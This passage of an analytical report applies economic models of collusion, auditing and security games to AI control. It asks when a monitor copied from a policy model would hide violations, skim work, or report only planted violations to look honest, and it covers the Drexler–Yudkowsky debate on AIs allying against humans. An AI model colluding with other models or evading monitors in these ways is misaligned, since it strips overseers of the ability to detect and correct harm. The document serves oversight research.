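Tirole notes that the supervisor becomes useful again if the principal has some other sign of quality, such as later complaints, and can tie the supervisor's pay to it. Collusion does no damage if the supervisor doesn't mind risk and the results come in as money. He can then take all the profits and pay the principal a fixed sum, so he loses money himself whenever he covers for the agent. A cautious supervisor would want extra pay for carrying that much risk.

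### Reports without proof

Much of a monitor's output is what economists call soft information, meaning the overseer can't verify it. A suspicion score of 80 out of 100 may be well founded, but the overseer can't confirm that from the number alone. Rewarding unfavorable reports gives the monitor a reason to make false ones, so the formula *R* ≥ *kS* is no longer enough.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) analysed this case in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*. The agent knows its own production cost, which is high or low, and the supervisor sees only a signal related to that cost. The supervisor can offer the agent a side deal that fixes what each will tell the principal and what one pays the other. The paper assumes that neither can go back on this deal, which gives collusion its best chance.

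They find that supervision is still valuable as long as the supervisor doesn't know the agent's cost exactly. The supervisor then has to design his offer under uncertainty. If he offers enough to win over either kind of agent, he may pay one of them more than necessary, and if he tries to save that money, the two sometimes fail to agree on the joint report that would pay them most. This friction makes collusion easier for the principal to prevent. A supervisor who knows the cost exactly can always agree with the agent on the best joint report, so the two act as one party and the supervisor's information is worth nothing to the principal. A signal unrelated to the cost is worthless too, so the principal does best with a partly informed supervisor.

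This result is a problem if the monitor is a copy of the policy, since the copy may know the policy very well. An overseer also can't count on the friction, because it arises from the supervisor and the agent bargaining over money, and two AI systems with the same aim have nothing to bargain over.

The share *k* need not be fixed either. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* derives a similar loss from the supervisor's dislike of risk. This loss varies with the amount at stake and the accuracy of the supervision, so an overseer that changes the penalties may change *k* as well as *S*.

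### Collusion before there is any evidence

So far the supervisor has found evidence and then decided whether to hide it. He could also agree with the agent beforehand not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore such agreements if supervision is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Otherwise the principal has to widen the gap between what it pays for a report with evidence and what it pays for an empty one.

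A short calculation shows why (own example). Let looking cost the supervisor *m*, and let it produce evidence with probability *f*. An agent with something to hide would pay up to *fS* for the supervisor not to look, of which *kfS* arrives. By not looking, the supervisor also saves *m* and gives up an expected reward of *fR*. He will look if

*R* ≥ *kS* + *m*/*f*.

With *S* = 100, *k* = 0.5, *m* = 2 and *f* = 0.2, the reward rises from 50 to 60. If looking costs 0.1 and produces evidence half the time, the extra amount is 0.2, which the principal can safely ignore.

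For an AI monitor, *m* is mostly computing time, which the overseer pays for anyway. The overseer can also record how much of the work the monitor read, but not how carefully. A monitor that colludes by skimming the work leaves less for an investigator to find, because it hides nothing and can truthfully report that it found nothing.

### A monitor that needs no bribe

Tirole's supervisor doesn't care whether the agent works hard. He keeps quiet only because somebody makes it worth his while. A monitor drawn from the same model as the policy might care about the outcome itself. Let *V* be the value to the monitor of the violation going through. Silence then brings it up to *kS* + *V*, and the condition becomes

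*R* ≥ *kS* + *V*.

With *S* = 100, *k* = 0.5 and *V* = 200, the reward has to be 250 instead of 50 (own example).

The two terms call for different remedies. Bribery is probably harder for AI instances than for people. Tirole points out that courts do not enforce side deals, which usually hold because the parties expect to deal with each other again. A stateless policy that will stop running in an hour has little to offer a monitor, and the monitor could not hold it to a promise. If the overseer also closes the channels between them, *k* may be close to zero. But that lowers the necessary reward only from 250 to 200, because a monitor that wants the violation to succeed doesn't need to hear from the policy.

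To reduce *V*, the overseer has to use a monitor with different aims or make the monitor's silence less likely to protect the violation, for instance by auditing its work, as the next section describes. *V* can also be negative. In this example, a monitor that dislikes the violation by 50 would turn down the full bribe even if the overseer offered no reward. A later section describes agents that reported cheating without being asked.

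The monitor may also place little value on the rewards the overseer can offer. If each unit of reward is worth only *w* to it, the reward must be at least (*kS* + *V*)/*w*, which is 2,500 at *w* = 0.1. The required reward grows without limit as *w* approaches zero, so no reward can sway a monitor that cares only about the policy's success. The overseer then has to rely on checks that do not depend on the monitor's cooperation.

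### What could count as a reward

The least speculative reading of *R* is a training signal. A developer can show a monitor many pieces of work, some with planted violations, and reinforce correct reports. As in the solver and auditor experiment described earlier, this can work even if the model has no desires. However, the developer has to know the right answers, and a monitor that recognised the planted violations could report those and stay silent about real ones.

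Promising a deployed system something in return for a report is much more speculative. The overseer could offer continued use, more computing time, wider access or, if the law changed as Salib and Goldstein propose, property. Any of these would work only if the system had stable preferences and believed the promise. A stateless instance also will not be there to collect a later reward and doesn't remember whether the overseer kept its earlier promises. The reward would have to arrive during the run or benefit something outside the instance that it cares about, such as other copies or a cause, and the overseer would need a record of kept promises that a new instance could trust. No experiment described here tests whether such a promise would win over a monitor with a strong wish to stay silent.

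### Remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues collected the methods people use against collusion and proposed a version of each for AI systems. Four of these methods affect the terms in the condition above.

| Remedy | Human practice | Proposed version for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from public contracts, prison | Lower training rewards or trust scores, loss of tools or shared memory, exclusion from the system |
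| Leniency | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent that hands over its records, and less for later ones |
| Rewards for informants | A share of the fines | A bounty for an agent whose report the overseer confirms |
| Rotation | Regulators change posts before they grow too close to an industry | Regular changes of model version, partners or monitoring arrangements |

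Leniency matters a great deal against human cartels because proof is hard to get. Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain in *Regulating Collusion* that successful prosecution in the United States seems to require evidence that the firms communicated. Unusual prices rarely suffice unless a whistleblower or one of the conspirators comes forward. A firm can save a lot by confessing. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An overseer of AI systems has an easier task in one respect, since it can record every message and withdraw a model on suspicion alone.

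Leniency works by making each colluder afraid that the other will confess first. Suppose that two colluders gain 10 each if both keep quiet. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 40, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first (own example). Each should confess if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. If each also values the violation's success at 200, that threshold rises to 91%. A bounty of 15 for the first to confess makes confessing better in the first case whatever the other does, but changes very little in the second. Copies that expect to make the same choice have even less reason to race each other to confess.

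Idowu and colleagues list several difficulties that human regulators face less often or not at all. Investigators may be unable to trace a joint outcome to a particular agent or training run. A developer can copy, reset or slightly alter a sanctioned model, and it is unclear when the resulting model counts as a new one with a clean record. Agents might file false reports against each other, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent might also have nothing to confess because it has no internal representation of the collusion it takes part in.

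Simulations give at least some support for sanctions. Idowu and colleagues describe one in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error reliably came to collude, then stopped almost entirely once the experimenters built a large enough penalty into the learning rule. In this simulation, the penalty was certain to affect the programs because they learned from it.

Rotation breaks up the long relationships that make side deals enforceable. Tirole thinks this is why organisations move managers around and pay for outside consultants, who know less about the firm but have little to gain from the people they assess. Anonymous refereeing at journals works similarly, because an author can't reward a referee they can't identify. Rotation adds little for stateless instances, which have no lasting relationships to break up. Replacing one copy with another also leaves *V* unchanged, so the overseer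 would have to rotate between models with different aims to change it.

When agents can talk but cannot pay each other, *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* suggests penalising evaluators whose verdicts follow the evaluated agent's information too closely. An overseer could likewise penalise a monitor that keeps repeating the policy's account of its work, although an honest monitor will also agree with an honest policy most of the time.

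Tirole's last remedy is bureaucracy. An organisation that can't trust its supervisors with discretion runs on impersonal rules instead. For example, a foreman might not be allowed to excuse a worker's absence, even if he alone knows that the reason is good. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be a rule that certain changes always go to a human reviewer, regardless of the monitor's assessment. Such rules waste some of the monitor's information, but they also leave the policy with less to gain from winning the monitor over.

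### Sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used language models to test enforcement by impersonal rules. Two models each ran a firm in a simulated market with two products. In every round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. The firms could not send each other messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes between rounds.

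Firms in such a market can collude without communicating by dividing it up, so that each makes mainly one product and faces little competition in selling it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with the Nash equilibrium of a single round. They scored the result from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

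The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating output or dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the public figures in each round and applied a published scale of sanctions. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension of several rounds. It could regain good standing by competing again. Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among the six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself.

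| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made hardly any difference on average. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, with its score rising from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion in this market.

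The written ban failed, but in the purchasing experiment described earlier, most models obeyed a plain command that carried no penalty. This may be because the purchasing rule named a single forbidden act, whereas the market ban concerned a pattern that builds up over many rounds. The ban also told each firm to keep maximising its own profit, which gave it a reason to break the ban.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of the sanctions with a condition much like the one for the inspection game. Collusion stops paying when the chance of enforcement times the expected loss from sanctions is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market brings in an extra 100 and enforcement is 50% likely, the expected loss from sanctions must be at least 200 (own example). Deterrence was far from complete. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of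 the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The firms mostly changed course after the program had caught them.

Several features of the design may make the result look stronger than it is. The program penalised high concentration and specialisation, the same two things the collusion score measured. The firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. And the designers chose the scale of sanctions because it had reduced severe collusion in pilot runs, although the reported results come from fresh runs done afterwards.

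The market was also very small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) accepts that enforcement was necessary to curb the collusion, but criticises studies of this kind for their restricted set-ups, often with only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to test larger markets and firms that can talk to each other, and they warn that agents may adapt to fixed thresholds.

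For AI control, the main limitation is that the firms had a known aim and the fines reduced what they were after. A policy with an unknown aim may not respond to any fine. The experiment also had no supervisor to win over, because the detector was fixed code that worked from public figures. An overseer can use the same kind of detector where violations show up in simple numbers. Judging whether a long program contains a deliberate flaw takes a monitor that understands the program, and such a monitor may have a *V* of its own.

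## Dividing limited checks when the monitor may side with the policy

If the monitor wants the policy to succeed, the overseer may have no reward large enough to make it report. The overseer then has to decide how far to rely on the monitor and where to use the few checks it trusts. Game-theoretic models of how to spread scarce guards over many targets are a good starting point, although they normally assume the guards are loyal.

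### Security games

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few resources to protect every target commits to a random allocation. An attacker who knows the probabilities, but not which targets are actually protected, then chooses one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used such models to plan patrols. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, put the savings to the US government at over $100 million.

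Each target *t* has four payoffs. The defender gets *D*ᶜ(*t*) if the attacker chooses *t* while it is covered and *D*ᵘ(*t*) if it is uncovered. The attacker gets *A*ᶜ(*t*) or *A*ᵘ(*t*). Covering a target never hurts the defender or helps the attacker, so *D*ᶜ(*t*) ≥ *D*ᵘ(*t*) and *A*ᵘ(*t*) ≥ *A*ᶜ(*t*). If the defender covers *t* with probability *q*, the attacker expects

*q* × *A*ᶜ(*t*) + (1 − *q*) × *A*ᵘ(*t*)

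from choosing it. The payoffs don't have to add up to zero, because the two sides may value the same target differently.

Suppose that a policy does one coding task and one medical task, and the overseer can check only one of them (own example).

| | Overseer, if checked | Overseer, if unchecked | Policy, if checked | Policy, if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in the coding task | 0 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
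| Violation in the medical task | 0 | −10 | −1 | 3 |

If the overseer checks the coding task with probability *q*, the policy expects 5 − 6*q* from a violation there and 4*q* − 1 from one in the medical task. These are equal at *q* = 0.6. If the overseer announces a slightly lower rate of 59%, the policy expects slightly more from a violation in the coding task and always chooses that task. The overseer then loses 0.82 on average. It checks the medical task, where it has the most to lose, only 41% of the time, because that is enough to deter a violation there.

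If the overseer and the policy chose at the same time, the overseer would check the coding task 60% of the time, and the policy would choose the medical task one time in six. The overseer's odds would be almost the same, but it would lose 1.67, about twice as much. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in a broad class of these games, the best odds to announce are also equilibrium odds when the attacker can't observe them, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has learned its odds. This result can fail if the attacker can choose several targets at once, and it failed relatively often in experiments with such games. An overseer of many instances faces such an attacker, so it has to find out what the instances know about its checks.

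The plan with 59% also relies on the policy never making a mistake. The two tasks are worth almost the same to the policy, so a small error in judgement would send it to the medical task, where the overseer loses 10 if a violation goes unchecked. In a common model of such errors, the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to *e*^(λ*U*), where *U* is the target's expected payoff and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better one. With λ = 1, the policy would choose the medical task 48% of the time, and the overseer's loss would rise from 0.82 to 3.2. If the overseer checked the coding task only a third of the time, it would lose 1.3 against a perfect policy but only 1.5 against this imperfect one (own calculation).

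*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in a model of computer networks where the defender places decoys. It compared the standard plan with one that allows for attackers' errors, in 144 scenarios where the defender had misjudged the attacker. The plan that allows for errors did better in all of them, by 46% to 175%. Most of the advantage came from ties between targets, which the standard theory assumes the attacker will break in the defender's favor. Even with the best plan for each type of attacker, the defender did worst against a moderately confused one. This is only one case study, on two networks, but it shows that assuming a perfectly rational opponent is not always the cautious choice.

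### Security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues propose three uses of security games in AI safety. When people supply training data, the overseer could decide which contributions to audit. Before a release, it could divide human reviewers and weaker language models among fields such as coding and medicine, where errors differ in frequency and harm. During deployment, it could decide which models to trust with which tasks. In each case, they expect a randomised plan to do better than a fixed one that an adversary can learn. They assume that the adversary knows the whole plan, which they accept will rarely be true but regard as conservative.

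This position paper contains no experiments or new theorems. It treats mainly people and institutions, rather than the AI model, as strategic actors. The attacker may be a contributor who corrupts the data, a user with a malicious prompt, or nature, which represents the worst possible failure. AI control adds the model itself to the possible attackers. The equations stay the same, but the payoffs become harder to estimate because the overseer can guess a fraudster's goals more easily than a model's.

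Kim and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs are hard to estimate even in their own setting. They also note that human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and that no unified framework covers them all. A monitor that might side with the policy is an extreme case because it is either the best check available or provides no protection.

### A strong monitor and a weak check

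In an example constructed for this report, the overseer has two ways to check a piece of work. The strong monitor is a copy of the policy. It catches 90% of violations if it is honest and none if it colludes, and either way it mistakenly blocks 2% of honest work. The weak check is an older model that never colludes. It catches 40% of violations and mistakenly blocks 10% of honest work.

If the overseer releases only work that both the monitor and the weak check clear, a violation gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% when the monitor is honest. If the monitor colludes, only the weak check can stop the violation. Honest work passes both with probability 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%.

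| | Safety if the monitor is honest | Safety if it colludes | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor alone | 90% | 0% | 98% |
| Weak check alone | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Both | 94% | 40% | 88% |

The 94% figure assumes that the weak check and the strong monitor make mistakes independently. If the weak check misses everything the strong monitor misses, using both is no safer than using an honest strong monitor alone.

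Let π be the probability that the monitor colludes. Alone, it catches 0.9(1 − π) of violations on average, which is more than the weak check's 0.4 only if π is below 5/9, or about 56%. Suppose the overseer can afford just one check per output and sends a share *s* of the work to the strong monitor. Its average safety is

0.4 + *s*(0.5 − 0.9π).

This is linear in *s*, so the best choice is to send everything to the strong monitor below 56% and everything to the weak check above 56%.

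An overseer that looks only at the worst case gives the strong monitor no weight at all, because every tenth of the work it moves there lowers the guaranteed safety by 4 points. A compromise is to minimise regret, meaning the shortfall from what the overseer would have achieved had it known whether the monitor was honest. Sending 56% of the work to the strong monitor, at random, keeps the shortfall to 22 points in both cases. (The match with the threshold of 56% is due to the same numbers appearing in both calculations.)

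When the overseer can use both checks, the arrangement with the greatest total value depends on *L*, the average harm per output without any checks, measured in units of the value of one honest output. For example, if one output in a thousand contains a violation and each violation does a thousand units of harm, *L* is 1. If the checks don't change how often violations occur, the best arrangement is as follows (own calculation).

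| Average harm *L* | Best arrangement as π rises |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Strong monitor alone up to 78%, then no checks |
| 1 | Strong monitor alone up to 16%, both up to 97%, then weak check alone |
| 10 | Both up to 99.7%, then weak check alone |

When the stakes are high, the overseer should therefore keep the strong monitor even if it almost certainly colludes. Removing it recovers less than 2 points of usefulness but gives up 54 points of safety if the monitor was honest.

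### The probability that matters

π has to be the probability that the monitor colludes when there is a violation to catch, which can be much higher than the overall probability that the model is hostile. If the monitor is a copy of the policy, a deliberate violation is evidence that the monitor is hostile too. If only hostile models commit violations and a hostile monitor always covers for its copy, π is 100%, even if the overseer thinks there is only a 5% chance that its model is hostile. With a monitor from an unrelated developer whose hostility was independent of the policy's, π could stay at 5%.

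Accidents bring π down again. Suppose that a hostile policy commits a violation in one task out of 1,000, and an honest one makes an equally harmful mistake in one task out of 10,000. With a 5% chance of hostility, about 34% of all harmful outputs would come from a hostile policy (own example). The strong monitor would still catch more harm than the weak check, because it would catch most of the accidents. An overseer concerned only with sabotage can therefore reasonably prefer the weak check, while one concerned with all harm prefers the strong monitor.

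### Human checks of cleared work

Suppose that, before release, human experts also examine a random 10% of the work that the AI checks have cleared, and that they recognise every violation they see. The delay counts against usefulness. This is again the report's own example.

| With human checks of 10% | Safety if the monitor is honest | Safety if it colludes | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 91% | 10% | 88% |
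| Weak check | 46% | 46% | 81% |
| Both | 94.6% | 46% | 79% |

The threshold for preferring the strong monitor to the weak check stays at 56%, because the human checks remove the same share of each one's misses. Adding human checks to the strong monitor reduces usefulness to 88%, just as adding the weak check does, but guarantees only 10% safety, compared with 40% for the weak check. The experts would have to examine 40% of the cleared work to guarantee 40% safety through human checks alone.

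Human checks are more valuable if the overseer acts on what they find. In the earlier example with a 10% audit rate, a colluding pair gets 9 violations through on average if the overseer withdraws the model after the first violation it catches. Adding the weak check reduces that to 1.2. As in the inspection game, the checks may also deter violations if the policy has something to lose.

The experts can also examine disagreements, where the weak check blocked work that the strong monitor cleared. Disagreements occur on about 10% of honest work. The overseer has already held the disputed work back, so examining it delays nothing else, and the experts can release the false alarms. Each violation they confirm is evidence against the strong monitor. An honest monitor misses one violation in ten and a colluding one misses them all, so each confirmed miss multiplies the odds of collusion by ten.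 An overseer that starts at π = 20% would reach 71% after one miss and 96% after two (own calculation).

But experts who review only disagreements won't find violations that both AI checks miss, so the overseer should reserve some of their time for random checks. The odds also change more slowly if a colluding monitor reports some violations to look honest, although the overseer then catches those violations.

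### Who checks the monitor

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that having a second monitor check the first, a third check the second, and so on can fail completely. In the model, no guardian has ethical motives, and any two neighbours in the chain can strike a deal to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. An overseer of AI systems has only limited rewards to offer, so it can't rely on the length of the chain. It can end the chain with a check that it has independent reasons to trust. The model excludes such a check because it assumes that every guardian is corruptible.

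*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a different approach, a contract that makes the monitor accountable for its own monitoring. The contract can work even if monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor observes. An overseer could hold an AI monitor accountable by planting violations and counting how many it reports. With the figures above, an honest monitor should report about 90 out of 100, but a dishonest one may report as many if it recognises which violations were planted.

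The overseer also has to decide how openly to act on the monitor's reports. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal, an agent and a monitor whom the agent can threaten with retaliation. If the principal intervenes exactly when the monitor reports something, the agent can infer from each intervention that the monitor made a report, which makes threats effective. The principal does better if it sometimes intervenes without a report and sometimes holds back after one. Random human checks have a similar effect because the policy can't tell whether a report prompted them. The benefit is probably minor with stateless instances, which have little opportunity to retaliate.

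### Should the overseer plan for certain collusion?

The main argument for planning on certain collusion is that nobody knows π, and a clean record isn't enough to determine it. If the overseer chooses its other checks as though the monitor caught nothing, then being wrong about π can only mean it is safer than it thought. And if the monitor is a copy of the policy, assuming certain collusion on deliberate violations may not even be pessimistic.

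Some economic results also support caution. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) consider a principal that can't commit to auditing, and find that an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. This gives the principal a reason to pay for an independent external auditor. In the example, the weak check corresponds to the external auditor, while the strong monitor is more like an internal one. Suzuki (2025), in *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency*, describes the choice between the two kinds as a trade-off involving their accuracy, how easily they collude and their fixed costs.

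The argument against assuming that collusion is certain is that the overseer would switch off its best checker, the strong monitor, to gain 2 points of usefulness. Its safety would then stay at 40% when it could have been 94%. It would also lose the monitor's help with accidents, which may be far more common than sabotage.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) analyses a principal that doesn't know whether its auditor is honest. To prevent collusion, the principal must reward every auditor for refusing bribes, even the honest ones who would have refused anyway. Tolerating collusion avoids this expense but weakens deterrence, because dishonest auditors will let some fraud through. In my own example, which ignores the effect on deterrence, each report saves the principal 100, and a reward of 50 is enough to keep a dishonest auditor honest. Paying the reward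 leaves the principal with 50 per case, while not paying it leaves an average of 100(1 − π), where π is the share of auditors who are dishonest. Tolerance is therefore better if π is below 50%. If a missed report loses the principal 1,000 instead of 100 and the reward stays at 50, tolerance is better only if π is below 5%.

The overseer can resolve most of the disagreement by first choosing independent checks that keep safety acceptable even if the monitor colludes, and then adding the monitor as a supplement. In the example, this guarantees 40% and achieves 94% if the monitor is honest. The conflict remains if the overseer lacks the resources for both, or if the independent checks alone are too weak to reach an acceptable level. A guarantee of 40% would be far too low for a violation that could cause a disaster, so an overseer that planned for certain collusion would have to keep the policy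 away from that task.

### Auditing many agents at once

The models so far have had one policy facing one set of checks. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a principal that audits a large population, such as people applying for benefits. The principal announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. If there are several equilibria, the agents jointly choose the worst one for the principal, so the model allows some coordination.

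In their small example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1 and always exposes a false claim, for which the penalty is 4. If the principal audits claims of 2 with probability *p*, an applicant entitled to 1 can expect 2 − 4*p* from claiming 2 and gets 1 from telling the truth. Lying is therefore more profitable when *p* is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4, these applicants are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium everyone claims 2. The principal's average payoff, including the value of giving people the right payment, is then 0.25. At a rate slightly above 1/4, everyone tells the truth and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. No rate is exactly optimal, because the principal can always do slightly better by lowering the rate closer to 1/4 without reaching it.

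A limited audit budget can make truthful claims unattainable. If the principal can audit no more than a quarter of the population, everyone claiming 2 is an equilibrium under any audit rule. Das and colleagues also show that the principal gains nothing by waiting to see all the claims before it sets its audit rates, provided that penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments and that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. They also give a fast method for finding an audit rule as close to optimal as the principal likes.

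This model also depends on penalties. Das and colleagues assume that an agent certain of an audit would never lie, which fails for an AI system with nothing to lose. The agents coordinate on a bad equilibrium, but each still pursues its own interests. A red team with a common aim could accept losses for some members if that helped the others, so the audit rates in this model might be too low to deter it.

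### Audits that respond to past signals

Overseers often use past results to decide whom to inspect. Akin and Heumann (2026) describe how American regulators flagged transplant centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its contract with Medicare, the public health insurer, or have to close.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) calculate how many audits such a system can save in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. In their setting, a company deposits money as security and is paid to answer queries with a particular language model, but it can cheat by using a cheaper one. A verifier reruns some of the queries, and the company loses part of its deposit if the verifier finds cheating.

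With a fixed audit rate, the deterrent weakens after each detection, because each penalty is a share of the remaining deposit. Suppose the deposit is 100, the audit rate is 10% and each detected case costs 20% of the remaining deposit (own example). The expected penalty for cheating falls from 2 to about 1 after three detections, while cheating still saves the company just as much. Confiscating the whole deposit at the first detection would solve this, but a single mistaken audit would then ruin an honest company.

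Shang and colleagues instead combine several measures, one of which is a suspicion score. The score is a running average of signals such as unusual word statistics or response times, and the audit rate is

base rate + β × suspicion score,

where β determines how strongly the audits respond. An honest company's score falls towards zero, so it faces only the base rate. In one calculation, raising β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the base rate needed for deterrence from 0.370 to 0.145. A company that always cheated would have an average score of 0.45 in this model, which adds 0.225 to its audit rate and brings it back to 0.370 (own calculation). The cheat therefore faces as many audits as before, and the saving comes from auditing honest companies less.

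Das and colleagues found no gain from adapting, but their principal responds only to the current claims, which the agents choose. The suspicion score adds separate evidence about one company over time, so the two results may not conflict.

The saving depends on the verifier being honest, its audits never being wrong, and the company cheating at a steady rate. The company must also have a deposit to lose and expect to stay in business, with a discount factor of 0.95 per day. The calculation uses deliberately weak penalties. With a much larger deposit, deterrence was so strong that the trade-off between β and the base rate disappeared. Shang and colleagues found that the signals responded to cheating in tests on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, but a substitute that matched the original model on every signal would remove the benefit. They list collusion among the open problems.

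In AI control, the strong monitor would be the natural source for a suspicion score, but a colluding monitor would keep the score at zero. An overseer that had reduced its base audit rate to 14.5% would then audit a hostile policy at only that rate when deterrence required 37%, so a fixed rate would have been safer. Using the weak check for the score avoids this problem, but its false alarms would lead the overseer to audit more honest work, which would offset some of the reduction in audits.

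## Many different reviewers: Drexler's proposal and the case against it

An overseer that can't trust one strong monitor could use many reviewers, so that a violation stays hidden only if all of them keep quiet. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that an overseer can make collusion among such reviewers very unlikely even if it trusts none of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expects sufficiently capable reviewers to cooperate anyway. Both men are discussing systems far more capable than people, but much of their reasoning applies to any panel of AI monitors.

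### Drexler's argument

Drexler first published the argument in a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025). He objects to picturing future AI systems as a single "them" that confronts humanity. He would organise AI systems more like a company. Several models would compete to propose plans, others would look for problems in the plans, and people would choose which plan to use. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan while separate systems report on their progress.

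He lists six conditions that affect how easily systems in such an organisation could collude.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| Refusals | it works even if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share a history and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
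| Communication | any system can reach any other | information flows through a few fixed channels |
| Repetition | they meet often and see each other's actions | each makes one decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

The overseer can arrange all six, and Drexler points out that a good designer would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals produce better answers, varied critics find more mistakes, and a system with few internal connections has fewer unwanted dependencies.

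Adding reviewers lowers the reward each one needs to report a violation, because one reviewer's silence is less likely to protect it when others may report it. The monitor in the section on Tirole's model valued a violation's success at 200, so without any bribe it needed a reward of 200 to report. Suppose there are 19 other reviewers, and each stays silent with probability 0.9, independently. The monitor's silence then protects the violation only if all 19 also stay silent, which happens 0.9¹⁹ = 13.5% of the time, so a reward of about 27 (13.5% of 200) is enough (own example).

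Drexler also considers a worst case in which every system, even in near isolation, infers that others like it exist and wants to cooperate with them. He argues that such a system would also infer that the overseer had included systems unlike it, some assigned to expose deception, and would then conclude that collusion was risky or impossible.

Drexler accepts that some groups of AI systems would collude. He disputes only the claim that capable systems would collude under every arrangement. A single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute that claim. He also denies that assuming universal collusion is cautious, because the assumption leads people to discard a method that could make them safer.

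### Yudkowsky's reply

In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) predicted that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He repeated the point in an online exchange with Drexler. He argued that if all twenty do better by cooperating, people, who are much less intelligent, should not expect to trap them into betraying one another. Each system could simulate a range of systems it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People can't join such an arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough.

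The systems wouldn't need similar goals to cooperate against the overseer. Suppose two systems each value control of the future at 1, and value both the other's control and being shut down at 0. If they get rid of the overseer together and toss a coin for control, each expects 1/2, which is better than being shut down. If their goals were exactly opposed, so that one's victory was worth 1 to it and −1 to the other, the coin toss would be worth 0 to each and they would gain nothing by cooperating. (The argument comes from the exchange, but the numbers are this report's own.) Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train systems with exactly opposite goals. But a reviewer only has to prefer reporting the violation to letting it through, which doesn't require opposing everything the policy wants.

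*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky. It lists two familiar ways rival systems might come to trust each other: reasoning alike and inspecting each other's code. Participants in the debate around it also cite colonial history, where a local leader who tried to play two foreign powers off against each other could fail because the powers understood each other better than he understood either.

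Copies are the hardest case for Drexler's proposal, since they have no rival goals for the overseer to exploit. He concedes that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and may support each other's deceptions when the questions differ. An overseer should therefore sometimes count any number of copies as one source of information. He adds that copies can't coordinate on new facts they don't share, and can't synchronize their actions without a common clock.

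### Where the two sides part

A reviewer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose it gets 100 for reporting, 200 if everyone stays silent and the violation succeeds, and nothing if it stays silent while another reviewer reports (own example). It should stay silent if it thinks the probability that all the others will stay silent is above 1/2.

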